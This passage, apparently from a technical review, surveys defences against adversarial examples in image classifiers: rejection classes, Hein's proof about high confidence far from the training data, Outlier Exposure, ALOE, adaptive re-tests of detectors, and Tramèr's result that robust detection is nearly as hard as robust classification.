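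The April paper compares the rejection class with one other defence, Xu's feature squeezing, using the numbers that Xu and colleagues had published. The rejection class had a lower average error against the two untargeted sign attacks and DeepFool, but a higher one against Carlini–Wagner. On CIFAR-10, its average error against Carlini–Wagner was 21.5%, while feature squeezing's was zero. But Xu's group had attacked its own networks with examples made directly on them, so the two sets of figures measure different things.

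### White-box tests

All of these results concern attackers who don't know that a rejection class exists. In the April paper, Abbasi and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that most online services don't publish their models or defences, but they accept that detectors are easy to break once an attacker has the details. The other papers also contain some white-box tests.

In the workshop paper, Abbasi and Gagné attacked each network using its own gradients, taking two gradient-sign steps of 0.2 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. An attack counted as successful only if the network classified the input as a wrong class other than the rejection class. These networks were trained on natural outliers without blends.

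| Attack | MNIST, plain | MNIST, rejection class | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, rejection class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 91.91% | 37.39% | 89.18% | 49.28% |
| Targeted | 94.48% | 35.76% | 86.86% | 58.93% |

These are large reductions, but two coarse steps are a weak attack. As with Grosse's network, the untargeted version can fail by ending in the rejection region, even if a wrong class that would count as a success lies just beyond it. The targeted version aims at a class other than rejection, but two steps may be too few to reach it. Abbasi and Gagné note that more steps would raise the success rates but also make the changes larger. Even with two steps, about half of the CIFAR-10 attempts succeeded.

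They also report the average size of the changes, which hardly differed between the networks: 0.034 and 0.035 for the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10. That doesn't show that the rejection class left the distances unchanged, because fixed steps largely determine the size. (The paper labels these figures as L2 norms, but changing all 784 MNIST pixels by 0.2 gives an L2 norm of 5.6, and the figure for MNIST is 0.187. They are presumably averages per pixel.)

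In the longer paper, Abbasi and colleagues moved clean images in the direction given by each attack and, instead of reporting success rates, counted how often the images entered the rejection region and how often they entered a wrong class. In networks with a rejection class, the images entered the rejection region more often than a wrong class. As a control, they also moved images part of the way towards their nearest neighbour of the same class, and most kept their correct label. This shows that the rejection region does not fill the space between ordinary images.

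In two-dimensional slices through the input space, the augmented network also assigned to the rejection class most of the areas that a plain network assigned to wrong classes. One axis of each slice followed an attack direction computed on a plain network, and the other followed a random direction perpendicular to it.

Abbasi and colleagues conclude from this that white-box attacks become harder, since an attack has to get past the rejected regions and may need more steps or larger changes. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much harder the attacks become. In the two-moons picture, a strip of rejection between the crescents blocks an attacker who moves in a straight line and stops at the first change of label. An attacker who knows about the strip can continue to the other side, which enlarges the change by roughly the strip's width. Establishing how much harder attacks become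 would require the distance from each image to the nearest point that the network accepts with a wrong label, and neither counts of regions nor slices along a plain network's attack direction measure that.

Abbasi revisited the question in the thesis, using 1,000 test images from each dataset and again attacking with the sign family and DeepFool. On MNIST, most attempts against the augmented network ended in rejection. On CIFAR-10, rejections were about as common as successful attacks, or slightly more common. As before, examples from untargeted attacks could end up in the rejection region. Targeted attacks could not choose rejection as their target, but many of their examples ended up there too. Abbasi is also the method's first author, so the thesis is not an independent test.

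The Carlini–Wagner attack is stronger and would apply unchanged, because the rejection output is already among the logits, as in Grosse's network. If an altered cat picture has a logit of 3 for "truck" and 5 for rejection, the optimiser keeps changing the picture until the "truck" logit exceeds the rejection logit. Intermediate images may be rejected, because only the final image counts. The two-step and region-counting tests do not measure this attack's success rate or average distance, which would show how much protection the rejection class adds.

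Such an attacker might not need the defended network's parameters. NotMNIST, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are public and the blends are simple to make, so anyone could train a similar augmented network and look for examples it accepts. Abbasi concedes in the thesis that carefully made adaptive examples could still evade the rejection class.

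## 2018–2023: Confidence far from the training data, and training on outliers

A network that has learned to reject one collection of images may still accept another. The augmented classifiers of 2018 did, and their designers could find the gaps only by testing. Over the next few years, some researchers looking for more dependable methods proved results about a network's confidence far from its training data and built networks that behave better there. Others trained networks on much larger and more varied collections of outliers. These networks became very good at spotting unfamiliar images, but an attacker could remove most of this ability by changing each pixel by one brightness level.

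### Why distant inputs get high confidence

Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up an input almost always drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%. The proof relies on the network being piecewise linear. As long as no ReLU switches between zero and a positive output, the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Inputs that make the same ReLUs positive form a region with flat sides, and a network has only finitely many of these regions.

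The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. The point tx moves along a straight line away from the origin, which for images is the all-black picture.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that has left one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter a last one and stay there.
3. Inside that last region, every logit is a constant plus a slope times t.
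4. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others. The gap grows without limit, and softmax turns it into a confidence that approaches 100%.

Suppose the logits of two classes in the last region are 2t and t. The gap is t, so the confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is 0.731 at t = 1, 0.993 at t = 5 and 0.99995 at t = 10. Adding constants to the logits could delay the rise but not prevent it.

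The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and the usual kinds of pooling. It has three further conditions. First, no two classes may have identical slopes for every pixel within a region, because the gap between their scores would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. Second, the direction must not be one of the rare ones in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. Third, the input must be free to grow without limit.

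Common fixes that act on the outputs don't prevent high confidence far from the training data. Suppose the logits for cat and dog are 2t and t, where t grows as the input moves away from the data. Dividing both by a temperature of 1,000 only delays the problem, since the confidence in cat still reaches 0.99995 at t = 10,000. A rejection class adds another linear logit, which may not have the steepest slope. If that logit is 5 − t, then at t = 1 the logits for cat, dog and rejection are 2, 1 and 4, so the network rejects the input. At t = 10 they are 20, 10 and −5, and the network classifies the input as a cat with almost full confidence.

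In an RBF network, by contrast, each unit's response fades with distance from a stored point, so for inputs far from all these points, every logit approaches zero and softmax gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this and gave a formula for the distance required. But Goodfellow's group had found that RBF networks generalise poorly.

Pixel values can't exceed 1, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a plain network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, which put most of the scaled images outside the valid range. They then projected these images back into the valid range. The plain networks were still overconfident, with over 95% confidence on 98.7% of the projected images for MNIST and 99.9% for CIFAR-10.

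### Training for low confidence around noise

Since adjusting the outputs can't solve the problem, Hein and colleagues changed the training. Half of each batch was ordinary images and half was noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. On the noise, the loss was the logarithm of the confidence, so training pushed the softmax outputs to be equal.

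A second version, which they called adversarial confidence enhanced training, applied the idea behind PGD adversarial training to noise. For each noise image z, the program used 40 PGD steps to look for the nearby image u with the highest confidence and then trained the network to be unsure about u:

minimise: average of loss(x, y) + average over z of the maximum, over ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ 0.3, of log(confidence at u)

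The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 10%.

| Input | Plain | Trained on noise | Trained on the worst point near noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst point near noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
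| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Training on plain noise lowered the confidence at the noise images themselves but hardly at all around them. Training on the worst points lowered it there too, even when the test attack ran for 200 steps instead of 40. It did not raise the error on ordinary images, which was 8.44% compared with 8.87% for the plain network. It also made high confidence harder to reach by scaling. The median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, and only 3.4% of the images kept a confidence above 95% once they were brought back into the valid range. A large enough factor still always produced high confidence, as the theorem requires.

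Among the unfamiliar images, confidence fell a lot on house numbers but not at all on CIFAR-100 images or classrooms. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are similar in structure to the training images.

The last row is the most relevant to adversarial examples. The network never trained on any, yet its average confidence on them fell from 100% to 63.3%. Hein and colleagues found this somewhat unexpected, because adversarial examples are close to real images and the training only acts far from real images. The drop is not enough for detection. A threshold on confidence had an AUC of 51.2% on CIFAR-10, which is about chance. This was still far better than the 3.4% for the plain network, which nearly always had higher confidence on adversarial examples than on real images. The AUC was higher on SVHN (77.8%) and MNIST (69.2%) but only 26.7%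 on CIFAR-100. The perturbations were large, with a limit of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, on all the colour datasets.

### An extra class that grows faster

The scaling problem arises because the logits of all classes grow at the same kind of rate, so any of them can win. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, therefore built an extra class whose logit grows faster than the others. Let G(x) be the outputs of the last hidden layer. An ordinary class has the logit w·G(x) + b. The extra class has:

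extra logit = v·G(x)² + b′, with every entry of v above zero

The square applies to each entry of G(x) separately. Suppose there is only one feature, g, and the "cat" logit is 5g and the extra logit is 0.1g². At g = 10 the logits are 50 and 10, so the network predicts "cat". They are equal at g = 50, and at g = 100 they are 500 and 1,000, so the network predicts the extra class.

Rashid and colleagues proved two things about this design. Whatever network produces the features, the confidence in an ordinary class can't approach 100% as the input is scaled up. If it is a ReLU network, the extra class also wins in almost every direction. The second proof follows the input into its last linear region, as Hein's does, where the features grow in proportion to t and their squares in proportion to t². It assumes that the features do keep growing. (Networks with layer normalisation, which rescales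 a layer's outputs separately for each input, never have the original problem, because their logits stay bounded.)

A rejection class learned in the usual way has a linear logit. Training on outliers shapes that logit only where there are outliers, and nothing controls which class has the steepest slope further from the training data. The squared class also needs training on outliers to handle unfamiliar images at realistic distances, but its formula determines its behaviour at great distances.

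Rashid and colleagues compared the two kinds of class on random noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six realistic test sets of unfamiliar images and noise. The table shows the average share of out-of-distribution inputs each network accepted over five training runs, with its threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images.

| Ordinary data | Out-of-distribution inputs | Plain network | Learned extra class | Squared extra class |
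|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 10,000 | 100% | 20.0% | 0% |
| SVHN | Noise × 10,000 | 99.4% | 80.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Six realistic sets | 51.1% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Six realistic sets | 77.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

One complete failure in five runs on CIFAR-10, and four on SVHN, would give the 20-point error bars on the 20.0% and the 80.0%. Far from the data, the learned class seems to either win or lose depending on chance differences between training runs. The squared class won every time, as the proof predicts, but there was no clear difference between the two on realistic images.

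These proofs have little bearing on adversarial examples. Two valid CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 55 apart in L2 distance, since each has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Noise multiplied by 10,000 is about 320,000 from the origin. Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples for random targets were on average 0.33 from real photographs. A guarantee that begins at some unspecified large distance doesn't cover them. Making the extra class win at 0.33 would cause it to reject real photographs too.

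### Outlier Exposure

Noise is an artificial stand-in for the unfamiliar images that a network is likely to meet. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real ones. Their method, Outlier Exposure, trains a classifier to give every class the same probability on a large, varied collection of outliers. At test time, the system rejects inputs whose confidence is below a threshold. The training loss is:

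average over ordinary images of −log p(correct class) + λ × average over outliers of −(1/K)·Σ log p(class k)

The sum runs over all K classes. With ten classes, the second term is smallest when every class has a probability of 10%, which gives a loss of 2.30. If the network gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, the loss is 4.15. For images, λ was 0.5.

For the SVHN and CIFAR networks, Hendrycks and colleagues took the training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and removed every image that also appears in CIFAR. They took networks that had finished ordinary training and trained them for ten more passes through the data with the new loss. The test outliers came from other collections, and the table gives the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of them.

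| Ordinary data | Plain network | After Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The gains are large, and they extend to outliers unlike those in training. An SVHN network trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis and letters from street signs. But a false positive rate of 38.5% on CIFAR-100 would still be far too high for most uses.

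The experiments also show which outliers work. When the outliers were ordinary images with added noise, the network learned to recognise only the noise. On CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was 37.3% with artificial outliers from a generator and 11.8% with real photographs. Variety also mattered. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 network to 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100, and the average precision (the share of alarms that are real, averaged over detection rates) rose from 78.5% to 85.1% and then only to 85.3%. This is a cleaner test than the 2018 comparison of SVHN with CIFAR-100 because all the outliers came from one collection, although the amount of data may still have grown with the number of classes. Amount alone seems to matter less, since 50,000 of the tiny images worked almost as well as the larger sample.

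Training on outliers depends on finding suitable data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the outliers have to be scraped, curated or downloaded. The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset is no longer available, so Rashid's group used 300,000 random images that Hendrycks and colleagues had released.

Researchers disagree on whether training a network to give outliers equal class probabilities works better than training it with a rejection class. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a rejection class with the same outliers and found it less competitive. Rashid and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests, Outlier Exposure accepted 11.7% of the realistic outliers on CIFAR-10 and 60.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.7% and 27.5% for a learned rejection class. The two groups used different outliers and test sets, which may explain the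 disagreement. Far from the data, Outlier Exposure accepted all of the scaled-up noise on both CIFAR datasets, as expected from Hein's theorem.

In a side experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable an image is, on CIFAR-10. It gave house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10 images, when it should have given them a low one. When they used it to detect house numbers, its AUC was 15.8%, far below the 50% expected by chance. Outlier Exposure raised this to 75.8%. A model that makes this error would be a poor choice for testing whether adversarial examples lie outside the training distribution.

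### Measuring how well outliers surround the data

Hendrycks and colleagues recommended variety but didn't offer a way to measure it. In *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019) replaced the 2018 histogram with three numbers, all computed from a plain network trained on the ordinary data. A developer can therefore compare candidate sets without training a new network for each.

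**Softmax-based entropy** measures how evenly the network spreads the outliers over its classes. If the network assigns a share pₖ of them to class k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. With ten classes, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, if the network spreads the outliers evenly over all ten, 1.61 if it spreads them evenly over only five, and 0 if it assigns them all to one.

**Coverage ratio** reflects where the outliers lie within each class, which the histogram could not show. For each outlier, the method finds the four nearest ordinary images in the network's feature space. The ratio is the share of ordinary images that are among the four nearest for at least one outlier. Even with 10,000 outliers, the ratio is only 5% if just 500 of 10,000 ordinary images are among the four nearest for any of them.

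**Coverage distance** is the average length of these links. Abbasi and colleagues treat it as secondary, because a set of outliers can be close to the data and still leave most of it uncovered.

The entropy and the coverage ratio must both be high. Gaussian noise had a high coverage ratio for an SVHN network but a very low entropy, because the network assigned nearly all the noise to a few classes.

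Abbasi and colleagues then trained an augmented classifier on each candidate set and tested each one on all the candidates. The table compares the real collections that the measures ranked best and worst. The researchers included UrbanSound, a set of city noises in ten classes, to test the idea beyond images.

| Ordinary data | Outliers used in training | Average rejection rate on outliers | Rejected ordinary inputs | Error on ordinary inputs |
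|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | iSUN scenes (worst) | 47.23% | 0% | 4.89% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 (best) | 99.88% | 0.34% | 4.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (worst) | 21.41% | 0.03% | 12.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (best) | 85.10% | 5.65% | 8.97% |
| UrbanSound | Spoken commands (worst) | 26.07% | 2.02% | 32.93% |
| UrbanSound | Environmental sounds (best) | 55.40% | 12.02% | 24.85% |

The measures picked the better set in all three tasks, by a wide margin. This is more convincing than the two comparisons of 2018, though each task still had only a handful of candidates. The averages also appear to include outliers from the collection the network trained on, which makes the weak sets in particular look better. For example, a CIFAR-10 network that rejected every house number and almost nothing else would average about 20%.

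The ranking was less clear for networks trained to give equal probabilities, as in Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-10, the recommended set gave the lowest share of accepted outliers (26.13%, compared with 34.44% for the next best), but two other sets gave a slightly higher AUC. The set ranked worst, SVHN, was marginally better than iSUN on both counts. Each network was tested only on the collections it had not trained on, so the comparisons aren't entirely even. The measures used to rank the sets seem good enough to avoid a very bad choice but not to rank similar candidates.

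### Outliers disguised as familiar images

All these detectors assume that nobody has altered the outliers. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *Better the Devil you Know*. Their attacker starts from an out-of-distribution input, such as a holiday photograph or pure noise, and adds a small perturbation so that the network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. This could help an attacker who has no suitable real image to start from. Such an attacker could put up a sign with a custom logo that a car's classifier reads as a traffic sign, or make a content filter block a harmless picture.

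Most detectors of the time rejected inputs that the classifier labelled with low confidence, so an attack that raised the classifier's confidence in a wrong label, such as "aeroplane", also got the input past the detector.

Sehwag and colleagues used PGD with full access to the networks and ran it for 100 to 1,000 steps. The table shows how often CIFAR-10 networks assigned the altered input to the attacker's target class.

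| Defence | Starting from a CIFAR-10 image | Starting from an out-of-distribution input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% (ImageNet) |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 22.9% | 87.9% (noise) |
| Training with a robustness proof | 15.1% | 29.1% (noise) |
| ODIN detector | not applicable | 81.6% (internet photographs) |
| Calibrated network | not applicable | 47.1% (photographs from VOC12) |

ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and nudges each input towards higher confidence before it applies a threshold. The calibrated network, a design Abbasi's group had also used for comparison, learns from artificial outliers. Both detectors detected up to about 85% of unaltered outliers, but in the worst case they missed 99.8% of the altered ones.

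The second row shows that the protection from adversarial training is local. Mądry's method protects the region around each training image, and noise lies far outside those regions, so the result shows a gap in the defence's coverage more than a failure of the defence itself. The network with a robustness proof did better, with an average confidence of only 32% on the successful attacks. But it was much less accurate on clean images, at 66.2% compared with 87.2% for the adversarially trained network.

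Sehwag and colleagues also suggest combining a rejection class with adversarial training. Using even 0.5% of the images in an outlier collection significantly improved robustness.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, tested Outlier Exposure against two kinds of attack. One alters outliers to raise the network's confidence, so that the detector accepts them. The other alters ordinary images to make the network's outputs more equal, so that the detector rejects them. An attacker might use the second kind to make a car ignore a real stop sign, for example. Each attack had ten steps and could change each pixel by at most 1/255, which is one brightness level.

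The table gives the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images, averaged over six test collections.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.67% | 99.98% | 81.72% | 100% |
| Adversarial training on ordinary images | 66.99% | 98.44% | 85.47% | 99.64% |
| Outlier Exposure | 4.47% | 99.99% | 56.49% | 100% |
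| Adversarial training plus unaltered outliers | 10.46% | 88.91% | 60.00% | 95.79% |
| ALOE | 5.47% | 53.99% | 61.99% | 92.01% |

Under attack, Outlier Exposure went from accepting one outlier in 22 to accepting practically all of them. The figure is so extreme partly because both ordinary images and outliers were altered. The model has low confidence on the altered ordinary images, so a threshold that still accepts 95% of them has to be very low, and the altered outliers pass it easily. With a fixed threshold, some of the damage would appear as rejected ordinary images instead. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell, from 98.54% to 25.13%, so the attacked detector usually ranked outliers as more familiar than ordinary images.

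This is the same weakness that Hein and colleagues had found with noise. Training lowered confidence at the outliers but not immediately around them, and the remedy was similar. Chen and colleagues' method, ALOE, runs PGD during training on both ordinary images and outliers. It looks for the change to each ordinary image that most raises the classification loss, and the change to each outlier that makes the outputs most unequal. It then trains on the changed images.

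ALOE greatly reduced the share of accepted outliers on CIFAR-10, and adding ODIN reduced it further, but the combination still accepted 41.59% of outliers after a change of one brightness level. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was small. ALOE did best on a dataset of German traffic signs, where the attack got 25.85% of outliers past Outlier Exposure but only 0.66% past ALOE. Traffic signs look much more alike than CIFAR-10 images do, so outliers are easier to separate from them, and even an ordinary network accepted only 1.13% of the unaltered outliers.

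Later work followed the same approach. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) describes variants of adversarial training as the most effective defences for both classification and outlier detection. It uses ALOE as a baseline, on the grounds that adversarial training without outliers is robust only for the known classes. *HALO* (2025) jointly trains the classifier and the detector to resist attacks, and reports that the improvement holds for transferred attacks and attackers of different strengths.

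### Guarantees near outliers

Results like those for ALOE depend on the attack. Ten steps of PGD may miss a nearby image to which the network assigns high confidence, so 53.99% is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. A certificate avoids this problem by putting an upper limit on the confidence at every point within a given distance of an outlier.

Interval arithmetic is one way to get such a limit. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 3x₁ − 2x₂, and both pixels of an outlier are 0.5. The gap is 0.5 and the confidence is 62%. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, both values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the gap is at most 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.0. The confidence therefore can't exceed 73% under any such attack. In a deep network, the same calculation is done layer by layer. The intervals widen along the way, so the final limit is often useless unless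 training has kept them narrow.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, sought guarantees for outliers altered by an attacker. In earlier work summarised by Rashid and colleagues, Meinke and Hein had trained a classifier together with two models of how the data are distributed, one for ordinary inputs and one for outliers. The classifier's answer counts only to the extent that the input fits the first model. Suppose there are ten classes, ordinary inputs and outliers are equally common, and an input is 99 times as probable under the outlier model as under the other. The classifier's answer then gets a weight of 1%, and equal probabilities for all classes get 99%. Even if the classifier is certain, the final confidence is only 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 11%. According to Rashid and colleagues, this method has provable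 guarantees far from the data and comes close to Outlier Exposure on standard tests. However, it needs a model of how images are distributed, which is harder to build than a classifier.

This kind of certificate can't cover ordinary adversarial examples, because it requires low confidence everywhere near a point, but the network has to be confident near a real photograph.

### Do outlier detectors flag adversarial examples?

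Chen and colleagues also tested the detectors on ordinary adversarial examples, made from CIFAR images by an unaware attack, again with a limit of 1/255. The table gives the share that each detector flagged as out-of-distribution at a false positive rate of 5%, so random flagging would catch 5%.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold on a plain network | 10.75% | 0.06% |
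| Distance in feature space (Mahalanobis) | 7.13% | 4.29% |
| Outlier Exposure | 12.22% | 4.36% |
| ALOE | 8.85% | 7.32% |

The detectors did barely better than chance, and in several cases worse, partly because most of them rely on the classifier's confidence. An attack that keeps raising the classifier's loss usually produces an input that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. That input passes a confidence threshold even if the attack wasn't designed to evade one. This would explain the 0.06%, but not the second row, where the Mahalanobis detector did no better even though it measures how far an input's features lie from the averages of the known classes rather than confidence.

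Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples with small perturbations should count as in-distribution. This is partly a matter of definition, because they assume that a change too small to alter an image's meaning can't alter which distribution it belongs to. By their definition, a detector that flags such an image has made a mistake. Hein and colleagues call adversarial examples out-of-distribution, but they use the term differently, and no experiment can decide between the two definitions.

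The results matter for using the over-generalisation hypothesis as a guide to building detectors. Outlier Exposure reduced over-generalisation on natural images about as well as any method of its time, accepting only 4.47% of unaltered outliers on CIFAR-10. Yet it accepted seven out of eight adversarial examples from attackers who weren't trying to evade it. The 2018 rejection class had caught a larger share of the adversarial examples from some attacks when trained on natural outliers alone, but those attacks used perturbations about eight times as large.

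## 2020–2022: Whether detecting is easier than classifying correctly

After Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors in 2017, many researchers still assumed that detecting adversarial examples was easier than classifying them correctly. By 2020 most designers were testing their defences against their own adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often too weak. A proof published in 2021 showed that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, although the classifier would take far too long to run.

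### Thirteen defences tested again

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from the leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the designers had tried an adaptive attack, which hardly anyone had done in 2017. The new attacks still got past all thirteen defences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended network. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the results.

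Four of the thirteen were detectors. Three were for images (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann; Yin and colleagues; Hu and colleagues), and one was for speech recognition (Yang and colleagues). A fifth system, a classifier by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, included a detection step.

Roth's detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the logits change, on the assumption that adversarial examples are more sensitive to noise than ordinary images. This test can detect the usual attacks because some stop right beside a decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label, and others continue until the network is unusually confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for adversarial examples whose logits resembled those of a real photograph from another class. The detector caught 17% of these, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. Once the attack also accounted for the noise, the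 detector caught none, and every example fooled the classifier.

Yin's system has one adversarially trained detector for each class. It was simple, its designers had tested it carefully, and Tramèr's group at first expected it to withstand attack. The one flaw in the designers' own attack was that it used part of its allowed perturbation on changes that did not help it evade the detector. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Yin's figures are accuracies under attack at a false positive rate of 5%.

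| System | Measure | Designers' result | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth | Attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| Yin, detectors check a separate classifier | Accuracy under attack | 30% | 11% |
| Yin, detectors also choose the label | Accuracy under attack | 55% | 37% |

The second version of Yin's system kept some robustness, but less than ordinary adversarial training with PGD provides. Tramèr's group doubt that a better attack would reduce that robustness much further, since more steps and restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. The speech detector failed completely. When the attack also had to evade the detector, the median change needed to produce a chosen transcription rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

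The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried, but each had to be tailored to the defence it targeted. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace this work, and AutoAttack can't be applied directly to detectors. Readers therefore had no standard attack to run on a new detector and no established result to compare it with.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

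In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) found a way to check a detector's claimed results without attacking it. He counts a system as robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the correct label and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of x. A system that rejects everything is not robust by this definition, because it does not accept x.

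Suppose that we have such a system and receive an image z, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from a clean image x. We can label z as follows:

1. Run the system on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

The search always succeeds if the system is robust on x, because x is itself within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. The search may find some other accepted image w first, but the label will still be right. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from x to w is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to w:

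d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Since w is within ε of x and the system accepts w, the system must label w correctly. The same reasoning applies to step 1, where z is only ε/2 from x.

For example, suppose that images lie along a line, with a clean picture of a cat at 0. The system labels everything from 0 to 1 "cat", rejects everything between 1 and 8, and labels everything beyond 8 "truck", so it is robust up to a distance of 8. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the system rejects it. The search then covers 0 to 8, where every accepted image is labelled "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 5, the search covers 1 to 9 and might return "truck". The guarantee therefore extends only half as far as the detector's.

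In the two-moons picture, this means dividing a rejected strip between the classes on either side. Tramèr compares the method to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits only 000 or 111, a receiver can detect one or two wrong digits, because the result is neither valid message, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer message.

The argument applies to each clean image separately, so it also holds for systems that are robust on only some images. If a detector meets both conditions at distance ε for 75% of clean images, the classifier built from it is robust at ε/2 for at least 75%. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean images, since it returns the detector's label whenever the detector gives one.

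### A search that nobody can run

If an attacker may change each value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to four brightness levels, each value can take up to nine levels. The image has 3,072 values, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to search. A gradient-based search is much faster but can miss an accepted image, just as an attack can miss an adversarial example.

The result still matters because the construction needs no new training data. It uses a detector that has already been trained and adds computation only when labelling an image. If the detector works as claimed, its designers already have enough data for a robust classifier and lack only a fast way to run it.

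Nobody knows how to turn extra computation of this kind into robustness. Tramèr points to evidence that the obstacle is a lack of data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the errors occur on new images. Schmidt and colleagues had proved, for an artificial task, that a more robust classifier needs more data however much computation is available. This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that extra computation can't help with real images.

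So a claim that a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 should be about as surprising as a claim that a classifier has 90% at 4/255. In 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. The detector labels an image z, then searches within ε/2 of z for any image that the classifier labels differently, and rejects z if it finds one. Suppose it wrongly accepted an altered image at distance ε from its original. The classifier would have to give the same wrong label to everything within ε/2 of the altered image, including the point halfway back to the original. But that point is also within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is supposed to be right. (The theorem is stated for any distance measure, but the proof needs this halfway point, which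 exists for L2 and L-infinity distances between images with continuous pixel values.)

This second construction rejects many clean images. It accepts a clean image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it, so the share of clean images it labels correctly cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy under attack. If that accuracy is 79%, the construction will reject or mislabel at least 21% of clean images.

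### What fourteen detectors imply

Tramèr applied the first result to fourteen published detectors. He estimated each one's robust accuracy by subtracting three rates from 100%: the error on clean images, the false positive rate and the share of attacks missed. For instance, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a 5% clean error rate and a 20% false positive rate, and missed at most 19% of attacks, so its robust accuracy should be at least 56%. The estimate is conservative because an image that counts towards two of the rates is subtracted twice.

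The table compares some of the claims with the accuracy under attack of strong classifiers at half the distance.

| Detector | Data | Claimed distance | Implied robust accuracy at half the distance | Classifier for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma (local dimension) | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
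| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
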